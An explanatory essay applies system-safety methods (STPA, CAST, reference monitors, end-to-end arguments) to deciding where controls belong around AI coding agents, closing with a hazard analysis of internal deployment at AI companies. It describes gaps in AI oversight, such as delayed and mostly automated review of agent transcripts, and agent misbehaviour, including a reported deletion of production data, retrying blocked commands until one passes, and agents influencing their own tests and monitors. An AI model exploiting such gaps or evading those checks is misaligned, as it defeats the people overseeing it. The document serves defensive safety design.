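# Where to place safety controls in systems built around AI coding agents

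## Coding agents, the layers around them, and hazard analysis by control structure

An AI coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs software by calling tools in a loop, with limited human input. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the results until the task seems finished. The model is only one part of the system. Other software passes it information and carries out its commands, the commands run on particular machines with particular passwords, automatic checks test the new code before it reaches users, and an organisation sets the rules. A safety constraint, such as a rule that the agent must never delete customer records, could be placed in any of these parts or in several at once.

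Engineers of aircraft and chemical plants have long had to decide which part of a large system should enforce a given limit. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and treats accidents as failures of control. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI, including coding agents inside AI companies. STPA is useful for deciding where to place safety controls because it makes the analyst write down, for every part of a system, what that part can do to the others and what information it has when it acts.

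### One task from instruction to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix an invoice page that shows the wrong date for customers in Japan. The harness, the software around the model, combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and perhaps some of the project's files, and sends all of it to the model as text. The model's reply includes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, such as reading a file, searching for a word or running a command. The tool call has no effect on any machine unless the harness carries it out. The harness can also block it or stop to ask the developer.

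If the harness carries out the tool call, the command runs in the execution environment. That may be a laptop or a rented server, with whatever files, network connections and credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) are there. The output goes back through the harness to the model, which produces the next tool call, and so on. After perhaps twenty rounds, the agent has found a function that ignores time zones, changed four lines of it and run the project's tests.

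The new code does not affect customers yet. The agent submits it as a proposed change, which starts the continuous integration (CI) pipeline, a system that automatically builds and tests every change. The pipeline rebuilds the program from scratch, runs the full set of tests, may scan for security flaws, and holds the change until a colleague approves it. A release step then puts the new version into production, on the servers that customers use. Someone in the organisation decided which tests a change must pass, who may approve it and who is called if the invoices go wrong.

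The story passes through five layers, each with its own kind of control.

| Layer | What it covers | A typical control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What training and written instructions make the model likely to do | An instruction never to touch the live database |
| Harness | The software that passes context to the model, executes its tool calls and can allow, block or ask about each one | A list of commands that run freely, with human approval for the rest |
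| Execution environment | The sandbox, credentials and outside services that determine what an executed command can affect | A database account that can read but not write |
| CI pipeline | The automated builds, tests, reviews and release steps between a code change and production | A rule that stops a release while any test fails |
| Organisation | The people, roles and policies that grant permissions, review work, respond to incidents and decide on deployment | A named person with authority to suspend the agent |

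A sandbox, in the third row, is a restricted area that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on public material to describe how a leading AI company might run coding agents on its own code. It assumes human approval for commands outside an approved list, sandboxes for at least some agents, manual review before agent-written code joins the codebase, automated monitoring with human audit of a minority of cases, and channels through which staff can report worrying behaviour. The paper notes that this list mixes documented controls with reasonable guesses, so it describes a plausible setup, and no particular company need have all of it. A single safeguard on the list can span two layers. In manual review, for example, the pipeline can require someone to approve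 a change, but that person belongs to the organisation and can meet the requirement without reading the code.

The boundary between the harness and the execution environment needs more explanation, since both stand between the model's output and the world and it is tempting to lump them together. The harness determines whether a command runs. It works from the request itself: the name of the tool, the text of the command, perhaps the folder. Credentials and outside services determine what the command can affect once it runs, and the harness may hold no record of them. Take the command that runs the shop's tests. A harness rule can sensibly allow it a hundred times a day. If the tests use a scratch database, all hundred runs are harmless. If somebody has left the key to the live database in a settings file, the same command, with the same wording and under the same rule, can overwrite customer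 records. The reverse case is just as instructive. An agent with no harness rules at all, whose only database account is read-only, cannot delete anything through that account, because the database server refuses the request. An analysis that merged the two layers would miss both cases. (How to choose between them for a given constraint is a separate matter, and theory has something to say about it.)

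### Accidents in which nothing fails

The older way to explain an accident is as a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this in the *STPA Handbook* with a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way under pressure, and flying fragments injure somebody. Breaking any link prevents the injury, so the engineer adds a lining, a thicker wall or a barrier, and estimates the risk by combining the probabilities of the separate failures. Fault tree analysis and several other standard methods use this model. It works if the parts behave much the same alone as they do together, and if their failures are random events with a known rate. Software meets neither condition. It does not wear out, and a program that correctly implements a mistaken requirement will do the wrong thing every time the triggering conditions arise.

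Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which something went wrong even though no component failed. In one, a rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto a ferry and switched off the engines, and the ferry's motion triggered the devices. The devices and the ferry had worked as intended, but the cars would not start on arrival, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks came.

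The 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands followed the same pattern, with far graver results. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) recounts it from the Dutch Safety Board's report. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. A protection system then closed the path to the flare, the plant's exhaust burner, to keep liquid out of it, but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded, even though the safety equipment had worked as designed up to that moment.

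Leveson's alternative to the chain is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system does not adequately enforce its safety constraints. A broken part is one of several reasons a constraint may go unenforced, so the chain of failures is a special case. Leveson's earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), gives the example of a valve. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability on a bench, as the probability that it meets its specification, but not its safety, which depends on what the valve connects to. Similarly, a laboratory can measure how often a coding agent's model writes a correct command, but whether a given command is safe depends on the credentials, data and services the agent is connected to.

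In STAMP, a control is any constraint on behaviour. Leveson and Thomas count physical interlocks, redundant parts, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, workplace culture and even self-interest as controls. A sentence in an agent's instructions, a read-only password and a company rule about who may approve a release are all controls in this sense. They differ enormously in strength, and STAMP puts them in one framework so that an analyst can compare them.

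### The control loop

The unit of analysis is a feedback loop in which a controller takes control actions that affect a controlled process and receives feedback about its state. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the state of the process. This model may be a person's mental model or just a few stored values in simple software. *Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for control: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe it. Without observation, the model becomes inaccurate. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring with the car deck doors open, believing they were shut.

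Real systems contain many stacked control loops, and a diagram of them is called a control structure. It shows who or what controls what, through which actions, and with what feedback. Authority runs down the page and feedback runs up. An element can both control and be controlled, as when an aircraft's automation controls the brakes under commands from the crew. In the invoice example, the developer controls the model through instructions, and the model controls the project's files through tool calls, which pass through the harness. A downward arrow means only that a channel for commands exists. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the commands will be obeyed, which is especially relevant when the commands are sentences and the controlled process is a language model.

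### The four steps of STPA

STPA is a hazard analysis method that Leveson and colleagues built on STAMP. Analysts use it to work out how a system could come to harm before it does. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is an example. According to Leveson and Thomas, the craft had to slow its fall with descent engines and shut them off the instant sensors on its legs detected touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

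The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. The analyst lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, here the destruction of the lander and the loss of its mission. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, such as the lander moving too fast for its height. "Sensor failure" would not qualify because it names a part and a cause, while this step describes only the dangerous state. Each hazard is then restated as a safety constraint, a condition the system must maintain to stay out of the hazardous state. In this example, the lander's speed must remain within a safe limit for its height.

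The second step is to draw the control structure. In the smallest version, a thruster controller can send a shutdown command to the lander and receives a touchdown signal from it. The controller's process model represents only whether the lander is on the ground.

In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each control action would be unsafe. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in one of four ways: it is missing, it is wrongly given, it is mistimed, or it is stopped too soon or continued too long. These four ways apply to the lander as follows.

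1. The controller does not send the shutdown command after landing. The engines go on firing against the ground, which the hazard above does not cover. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete, so the analyst goes back and adds one.
2. The controller sends the command while the lander is in the air.
3. The controller sends the command too late after touchdown.
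4. A continuous action ends too soon or lasts too long. A shutdown command has no duration, so this entry is empty for it, but the braking thrust itself could stop short.

Each entry must state the real condition that makes the action dangerous, such as "while the lander is in the air". It should not say "when the controller has wrongly registered a landing", because that is a cause, and causes belong to the next step. An entry is included even if a safeguard already exists, since STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work. Inverting the second entry gives a constraint on one controller, which must not send the shutdown command while the lander is in the air.

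The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, the causal paths by which an unsafe control action or a hazard arises. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes by where in the control loop the problem lies. In the first, unsafe controller behaviour, the touchdown signal correctly shows that the craft is airborne but the controller shuts off the thrusters anyway, perhaps because it is designed to ignore that signal once it has flagged a fault. In the second, unsafe feedback, the signal is wrong or missing. In the third, which concerns the control path, the controller sends no shutdown command but the thrusters receive one, from another controller or from a delayed message. In the fourth, unsafe process behaviour, the thrusters receive no shutdown command but stop anyway, for example because the fuel has run out.

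The real lander's crash is a case of unsafe feedback, and Thomas shows how an analyst could have identified the cause without knowing the outcome. If the sensor works to specification but reports touchdown while the craft is still in the air, its input must have been vibration above some threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers what could shake the legs in flight, and they can readily name causes such as the legs unfolding or a parachute opening. A failure-based assessment might instead have calculated that three touchdown sensors would fail together once in a billion times. That figure could be accurate but irrelevant, because the crash didn't require any sensor to fail.

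The classes carry over to software easily enough. Suppose the unsafe control action is a coding agent ordering the deletion of a database that holds live customer data. The file the agent had just read may have labelled the database correctly, and the model issued the command anyway. The label may have been wrong. The agent may have requested the removal of one table, and a script between the agent and the database widened the request. Or the agent may have requested nothing, and the hosting service erased the data when an account expired. A better-behaved model helps most with the first of these cases and hardly at all with the last.

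### What the method costs and how far to trust it

STAMP covers every cause of accidents, as Leveson and Thomas say, so no accident could count against the model. It has to be judged by whether analysts who use it find things that others miss. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that the older methods found, plus others. Leveson's 2026 paper is more cautious, at least about the process industry. It reports that very few scientific comparisons with that industry's standard method exist, and that the published ones often compare experts in the old technique with novices in the new one.

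The comparison Leveson rates highest involved a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which searches for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The study produced 436 actions but did not identify that a gas supply valve had to close when one unit shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with comparable experience, who did not know about the fire, later analysed the same system from the early design information. Both methods found ordinary physical faults such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, the main difference was in matters the HAZOP had not adequately considered. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one plant.

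STPA takes considerable work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied it to a deliberately simple system, a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails, and used a language model to do much of the listing. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards at the system level. These numbers depend on how finely analysts choose to divide the problem. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their own work also depends on such choices, and that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. An STPA result is therefore best read as an argument that others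 can inspect, and a long list of hazards does not show that the analysis was thorough.

### CAST, for accidents that have already happened

The companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies the same model to investigating a loss that has occurred. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the investigator sets out, for each component in the control structure, its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the context that explains them, and the flaws in the process model that contributed.

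The operators at Moerdijk raised the heat when it was already too high and did not use the manual trip switches. These actions look culpable at first, so an analyst using CAST examines what the operators believed and why. They had no training in starting up the plant, and the automated control system, set up for normal running, gave them little or no help. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the alarms and pressure swings were a normal part of a restart, and like the designers they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this belief, but the composition of the catalyst had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

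The analysis then moves up the control structure. Management had left the start-up instructions to operators who lacked the experience to write them, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. There is less information about the higher levels because the original investigators had not asked the designers and managers why they made their decisions. Leveson could only guess at some of the reasons from the published report.

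## What theory says about where a constraint belongs

A hazard analysis produces a list of safety constraints, and somebody must then decide which part of the system will enforce each one. STPA narrows the choice because the control structure shows which controllers could act, but the reasons for preferring one controller to another come from older work. Control theory covers what any controller needs to succeed. Computer security and network design address which layer of a machine should carry out a check, a question engineers were already debating in the 1970s. The advice from these fields conflicts in places, and coding agents make the conflict quite clear.

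### What a controller needs

The four conditions for control in *Engineering a Safer World* (goal, action, model and observation) come from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller must meet all four. In the online shop, the database server receives every deletion request and can reject any of them, but it won't protect customer records unless somebody sets its permissions to do so. The shop's owner wants to keep the records and could withdraw the agent's access in a minute, but does not see individual commands.

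Designers often believe they have provided for observation when they have not. The book mentions accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and the panel showed that it had moved. The designers had wired the panel to register only that power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved. A log line reading "backup complete" has the same weakness if it records only that the copying program finished.

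Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who apply control theory to safety management, give almost the same four conditions, but they require a preference function where Ashby requires a goal. A preference function ranks outcomes against each other. A coding agent nearly always has the goal of finishing its task, but a safety constraint requires that keeping the data rank above finishing.

The conditions apply at every level of a control structure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes such a structure for a whole society, running from government through regulators, company, management and staff down to the hazardous process. Laws, policies and plans pass down the levels, and reports and reviews pass up. Each level has to interpret what it receives from above, because a general rule leaves out the local details needed to make it work.

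The levels also respond at very different speeds. Technology changes faster than management, and management faster than legislation. Rasmussen's example is American workplace safety, where regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop a detailed rule. The remedy was a "general duty clause", which requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards but lets them choose how, so that people who know the context write the detailed rules. *Engineering a Safer World* similarly recommends handling any kind of delay by giving responsibility to a lower level that gets information sooner.

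For each controller in the hierarchy, Rasmussen asks what its objectives are, what information it has about the actual state of the system, whether it is competent to act, and whether it will stay committed to safety under commercial pressure. On information, he writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

### Checks that every action must pass

Computer security starts from a less trusting assumption. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had mostly kept outsiders out, but the panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run any program. A coding agent, malicious or not, is in much the same position because it has legitimate access and runs programs that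 nobody has read.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. Anderson requires that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every attempt, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

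The system must invoke the security mechanism every time, so Anderson counts any program that runs with the check suspended as part of the mechanism. Such programs must therefore also be tamper-proof and small enough to test. The report applies this to a Honeywell computer of the time, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program called on the operating system, which ran mostly with the confinement switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Security testers had already broken into it several times.

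The invoice example has the same gap when a harness rule lets the agent run the project's tests freely. By Anderson's reasoning, the test suite has become part of the safety mechanism, and the agent can edit it. A database server that checks every statement against the account's permissions comes much closer to a reference monitor, although it is too large to test completely.

Anderson also says that even on the machines of 1972, a system could safely serve users with different clearances if its builders were trustworthy and its users could only submit queries, with no means of general programming. An agent with a command line is doing general programming, but one whose only tools read a file and propose an edit is closer to the query user, and a harness check can cover everything it does. How much a harness can guarantee therefore depends heavily on how general the agent's tools are.

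Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles (reproduced for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017). One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. To do this, the system must reliably identify the source of each request. It cannot if the agent uses the developer's password, because the database server then receives identical requests from both. The principle also gives reason to doubt any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, such as an "always allow" button in a harness, since the authority may have changed in the meantime.

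Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it is worth having even if the agent is never malicious. They also recommend fail-safe defaults, which means the system denies access unless a rule permits it. Mistakes in a list of permitted commands are usually easier to notice, because they tend to block something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden commands tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

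### What low layers cannot judge

Nine years after that paper, Saltzer co-wrote the best-known argument for moving functions to higher layers. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a lower layer cannot completely and correctly implement a function that depends on knowledge only the application has. At best, the lower layer can supply a partial version, which may be worth having for speed.

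The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network in packets, and the second reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. Either disk may return bad data, either machine may corrupt the file in memory or crash, and the network may lose or alter a packet. A perfectly reliable network prevents only the network errors. The application still has to read the finished copy back, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), compare it with the original's, and start again if they differ. Once it does this, a more reliable network reduces retries but does not make the result any more correct.

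The paper also describes a network at MIT that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. Programmers took this to mean that the whole path was reliable, but the checksum did not protect data while a gateway copied it inside its own memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes during this copying about once in every million bytes. Many source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and their owners had to compare the corrupted files with old listings by hand.

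The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, acknowledged each message it delivered, but this was of little help to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Similarly, a backup service can report that it has stored a copy, but only a trial restore into an empty database, followed by a comparison with the original, shows that lost data can be restored.

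Judging a command can also require knowing its purpose. A command that deletes ten thousand customer rows may be a catastrophe, or it may be what a lawful erasure request requires. The database server receives the same statement either way, so only someone who knows about the request can tell the two apart. Anderson's requirements are therefore a reason to put checks at a lower layer that every action must pass through, while the end-to-end argument is a reason to put them at a higher layer with enough information to judge the action.

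The two positions are less opposed than they look, and Saltzer and colleagues give the reason in a passage on encryption. An application that needs privacy should encrypt its own messages, because only it can manage the keys in the way it needs. Automatic encryption by the network can still be useful for stopping a misbehaving user or program from sending out information that should stay inside. The end-to-end argument applies most clearly when the application needs the function and can be relied on to help provide it. When the application itself must be constrained, a low-level check does what the application cannot do for itself. A coding agent needs both kinds of check, often for the same command.

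### One constraint at five layers

One example is the constraint that the agent must not destroy production data that cannot be restored. It applies when a command destroys data, the data are in production, and no usable copy exists. The table shows whether each layer has the authority to enforce the constraint, the information to apply it, the time to act, and independence from the agent. Independence matters because a check the agent can alter gives no assurance, which is the reason Anderson gives for tamper-proofing.

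| Layer | Authority | Information | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Can decline to propose the command | Has the task and its purpose; infers the rest from text | Before the action | None |
| Harness | Can block a tool call, but not what an allowed program does next | Has the wording of the command, often not its effect | Before the action | Partial; lost if the agent can edit the settings |
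| Execution environment | Can reject any operation on the data | Has the account, the operation and its target, but no purpose | At the moment of action | Strong, if the agent cannot change permissions |
| CI pipeline | Can stop a release, but not a direct command | Has the whole code change, seldom the real data | Before release | Partial; the agent may have written the tests |
| Organisation | Can grant or withdraw any permission | Can establish all three facts, given effort | Ample beforehand, too little during the action | Strong, unless people rely on the agent's own account |

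The model is the only automatic controller here that has information about an action's purpose before the action runs. It can distinguish deleting a test customer's records from deleting a real customer's, which no permission setting does well. But its information about the shop's systems comes from file names, comments and settings. If a settings file labels the live database "staging", the usual name for a test copy, a model that follows its instructions perfectly may still delete it. The model is also checking its own commands, so any confusion that produced a command is likely to affect its assessment of that command.

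The harness can partly compensate for a misleading label that hides a production target. Its owner can give it a list of production addresses that people maintain and the agent can't access. The harness can then block any command that combines a deletion with one of those addresses. This works only if the command itself contains the address, so a script that looks up the address at runtime will get through.

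The database server receives the operation in its final form, after any script has widened or redirected it. It still has no record of whether a usable backup exists, because another service holds that information. The simplest solution is to give the agent's account no right to delete anything in production, so that it no longer matters whether the data could be restored. This constraint is stricter than the original and requires less information, but it also blocks harmless deletions. Much of the practical disagreement over whether to use low or high layers is about how much legitimate work to block in exchange for a cruder rule that a low layer can enforce reliably.

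A proposed change may include a migration, a script that alters the database's structure at release. A migration can delete a column of customer data, just as a typed command can. The CI pipeline can run the migration on a copy of the database, count the rows before and after, and hold the release if the counts differ. It can't check commands the agent runs directly, because those don't go through the pipeline.

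The organisation is too slow to judge single commands, but it has time to set up controls before the agent starts work. It can create a separate account for the agent, pay for backups under different credentials, and require a trial restore every month. As in Rasmussen's ladder, the upper level controls the process by writing the rules that the lower levels apply. To keep those rules sensible, the organisation needs reports from below, such as how many deletions the server rejected and when a restore last succeeded. *Engineering a Safer World* makes a similar point about the manager of an oil refinery, whose decisions depend on a model of how well the staff have maintained the safety equipment. That model can be less detailed than an operator's, but it has to be current.

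### Whether a control can act in time

*Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes passive controls, which maintain safety just by being there, from active ones, which have to detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs. In an old railway signal, a passive control, weights pulled the arm to "stop" if the cable broke, so nothing had to detect the break. Designers often have good reasons to choose active controls, which allow more functions and flexibility, but every step takes time and can go wrong. The nearest software equivalent of the weighted arm is a machine that has no key to the live database.

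For an active control, the requirement is an inequality:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene < time until the harm is done*

Carlucci and colleagues point to a 30-minute monitoring delay in public accounts of how AI companies oversee their own agents. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent reportedly deleted production data in nine seconds. The two figures come from different settings, and no single system is known to combine them, so the comparison shows only the scale of the problem. Thirty minutes is 200 times as long as the deletion took, so detection alone would break the inequality even if the decision and the intervention took no time. A monitor ten times as fast would still break it.

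Two changes are therefore more promising than making the monitor faster. The first is to hold the command until somebody has reviewed it. The harm cannot begin before the decision, so the inequality holds however slow the reviewer is, but the work has to wait. The second is to lengthen the time until the harm is done. If the hosting service keeps deleted data for 72 hours before erasing them, the nine-second command destroys nothing for three days, a period 144 times as long as a 30-minute delay. The execution environment then gives the people above it time to respond. This works only if the agent's credentials cannot also empty the holding area and a person checks within the three days.

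Some delays are less visible than a monitoring interval. *Engineering a Safer World* describes three kinds of delay: actuators may respond late to commands, the process may react slowly, and sensors may sample only at intervals. With a coding agent, a revoked access token may remain valid until it expires, and a deletion already sent to a hosting service may continue after somebody stops the agent. Estimates of response time that end when a person presses the stop button omit both delays.

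### Misses that share a cause

No row of the table is satisfactory in every column, which is a reason to use several layers. The usual numerical argument is stronger. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous commands. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given dangerous command is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Reliability engineers often relax it with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each layer's misses comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once. Let *q* be the miss rate of one layer and *n* the number of layers. The joint miss rate is then approximately

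*βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ*

If *q* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and β = 0.2, a fifth of each layer's misses share a cause. The common part is then 0.02, and the independent part is 0.08³, or about 0.0005. The total is about 2%, twenty times the figure for independent layers.

Almost all the remaining misses have a common cause, so a fourth layer of the same kind reduces the total only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Two independent layers would miss 1%, fewer than all four of these. Even if just one miss in a hundred has a common cause, the joint miss rate for three layers roughly doubles, from the original estimate of 0.1% to 0.2%. Working to remove shared causes will usually reduce misses more than adding another layer.

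Such causes are easy to find in the data example. An instruction to the model, a harness rule and a human approver may all rely on the same wrong label. A backup may be stored under the same account as the database it copies. The model that reviews a command may be the one that wrote it, with the same blind spots. One team may set the policy for every layer, which Carlucci and colleagues say could cause all the layers to drift together.

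The 2% figure is an illustration, and there are reasons to distrust any calculation of this type. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise multiplying small failure probabilities for separate components and then ignoring the risk because the product is tiny. They also reject the "Swiss cheese" model, in which defences are slices with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up, because it treats failures as random. Rasmussen had earlier argued, from court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, that the organisations had moved steadily towards the accident under pressure to cut costs, and that the accidents were not coincidences of independent failures.

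These objections also apply to the beta-factor model, because it treats β as fixed when β can grow under steady pressure. An agent that tries to finish its task after a refusal by trying other commands until one passes is not producing random failures either. Both effects would push the true figure above 2%.

### What additional layers cost

Even if three layers share a fifth of their misses, together they reduce the miss rate from 10% to about 2%. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege gives another reason to use several layers. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock with one because different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open it. In the shop, a permanent deletion would need both the agent's request and a credential that only a person holds.

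One drawback of adding layers is that they block more harmless work. If the layers are independent, the chance that all of them miss a harmful command is the product of their miss rates, but the chance that at least one stops a harmless command is roughly the sum of their false-alarm rates when those rates are low. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer wrongly stops 2% of harmless commands. Three layers together then stop nearly 6%, and the chance of at least one needless interruption in a task of twenty commands rises from about 33% with one layer to about 70% with three. Overlap between the layers makes this increase smaller, but it also weakens detection. The same pattern will appear with any layer that must check every command an agent runs.

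Approval requests also take time and attention. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, intended to create an occasion for human judgement. If ten agents each issue 200 commands a day and a tenth of these need approval, somebody has to answer 200 requests, which takes an hour and forty minutes at thirty seconds each. In Rasmussen's account, people at work look for the easiest way to meet their targets and management presses steadily for lower costs, so practice moves towards the edge of what is acceptable. This suggests that people might start approving requests without reading them.

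Layers can also weaken one another. Rasmussen observes that when a system has redundant defences, breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect, so the defences tend to decay unnoticed. The MIT programmers left out their own check because they had heard about the network's. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a Milstar satellite lost to a typing error in a data file. The error got through partly because each group believed that another was testing the software with the real file. An organisation that relies on three layers therefore has to test each one on its own, or it will not find out when only one still works.

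Kroll and colleagues prefer designing the system so that the dangerous state cannot arise to guarding against it. The shop could give the agent a disposable copy of the database, filled with invented customers, and no access to the real one. It would then need no monitor or approvals to enforce the constraint on that agent. The agent could still do most bug fixes, including the invoice date, equally well. Repairing damaged customer records would still require access to production, so the shop would have to choose among the layers for that task.

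## Published hazard analyses of a coding agent inside an AI company

An AI company that lets a coding agent change the company's software takes a risk that the online shop does not. The software includes the tests, monitors and training systems the company uses to check its models, so one mistake by an agent can make the next one harder to find. Carlucci and colleagues published a hazard analysis of this situation in June 2026. They want to prevent what they call internal-deployment loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. They include an ordinary bug or a lax password policy only if it plausibly contributes to that state.

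Carlucci and colleagues considered putting a number on the risk and decided against it. A numerical model divides a threat into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no record of past catastrophes, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are still too immature to provide those probabilities. The researchers instead used STPA and two other qualitative methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a stated plan of operation for gaps. Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to trace how normal variation in everyday work can combine into a bad outcome even when every control works as designed.

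### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues built their model of a generic company from safety frameworks, risk reports, blog posts and legislation, and drew the system boundary around the whole organisation. Their analysis is most concrete on monitoring, for which two companies have published figures.

Anthropic gave figures for its monitoring in an April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model. AI monitors read transcripts of agents' work after the fact and flag suspicious ones. A second automated stage discards 95% of the main monitor's flags and sends a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Staff read around 50 transcripts a week. In a small trial of the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a simulated-attack exercise into a day's traffic, and four reached the researcher. Staff decide how much effort to put into investigating each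 case that reaches them. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model.

The OpenAI figures that Carlucci and colleagues report include about 99.9% coverage of internal coding traffic, the 30-minute review delay, and roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or about 46 a week. The two companies count different things, but in both accounts people look closely at tens of cases a week and software handles the rest.

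Review may come later than the 30-minute delay suggests. According to Carlucci and colleagues, both companies describe monitoring that happens after a session ends, and Anthropic says its staff often give the model tasks lasting hours or a day. If the 30 minutes start only when the session ends, a harmful command run ten minutes into an eight-hour task would not be reviewed for more than eight hours.

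Some of this has changed since June. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August, says the company has extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Both changes address gaps in coverage, but they don't necessarily shorten the delay, because offline monitoring happens after the event.

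### Six losses and eight hazards

The analysis begins with six losses that the company's executives would find unacceptable:

1. loss of intellectual property or proprietary information
2. loss of integrity in ethical standards or safety policies
3. loss of reputation
4. loss of revenue or shareholder value
5. loss of regulatory compliance or legal standing
6. loss of human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or codebase

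Carlucci and colleagues focus on intellectual property and human control. They regard loss of control as the risk most distinctive of internal deployment because it can build up gradually without any dramatic failure.

All six are losses to the company. A stolen model is lost property from the company's point of view and uncontrolled proliferation from society's. The analysis keeps these two levels apart because mixing them would have made it too diffuse to act on. That choice is reasonable, but it means that a harm that falls entirely on outsiders is included only through its effect on the company's reputation, revenue or legal position.

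They derive eight hazards from the losses. They do not assign the hazards to layers, so the layers in the last column below are inferred from the constraints they attach to each hazard.

| Hazard | State of the system | Layer best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more technical permissions than its task requires | Execution environment |
| H-2 | Agent output enters the codebase or infrastructure without effective independent verification | CI pipeline |
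| H-3 | Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person | Organisation |
| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Organisation |
| H-5 | The agent has a task beyond the range for which the company has validated it | Organisation |
| H-6 | The agent works faster than the oversight pipeline can detect and intervene | Harness and execution environment |
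| H-7 | The system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, monitoring tools or training data | CI pipeline and execution environment |
| H-8 | The deployment creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown | Execution environment and CI pipeline |

The model layer does not appear in the last column, partly because the analyses were meant to find risks that tests of the model alone would miss. Better training would make an agent less likely to misuse an excessive permission, but would not remove the permission.

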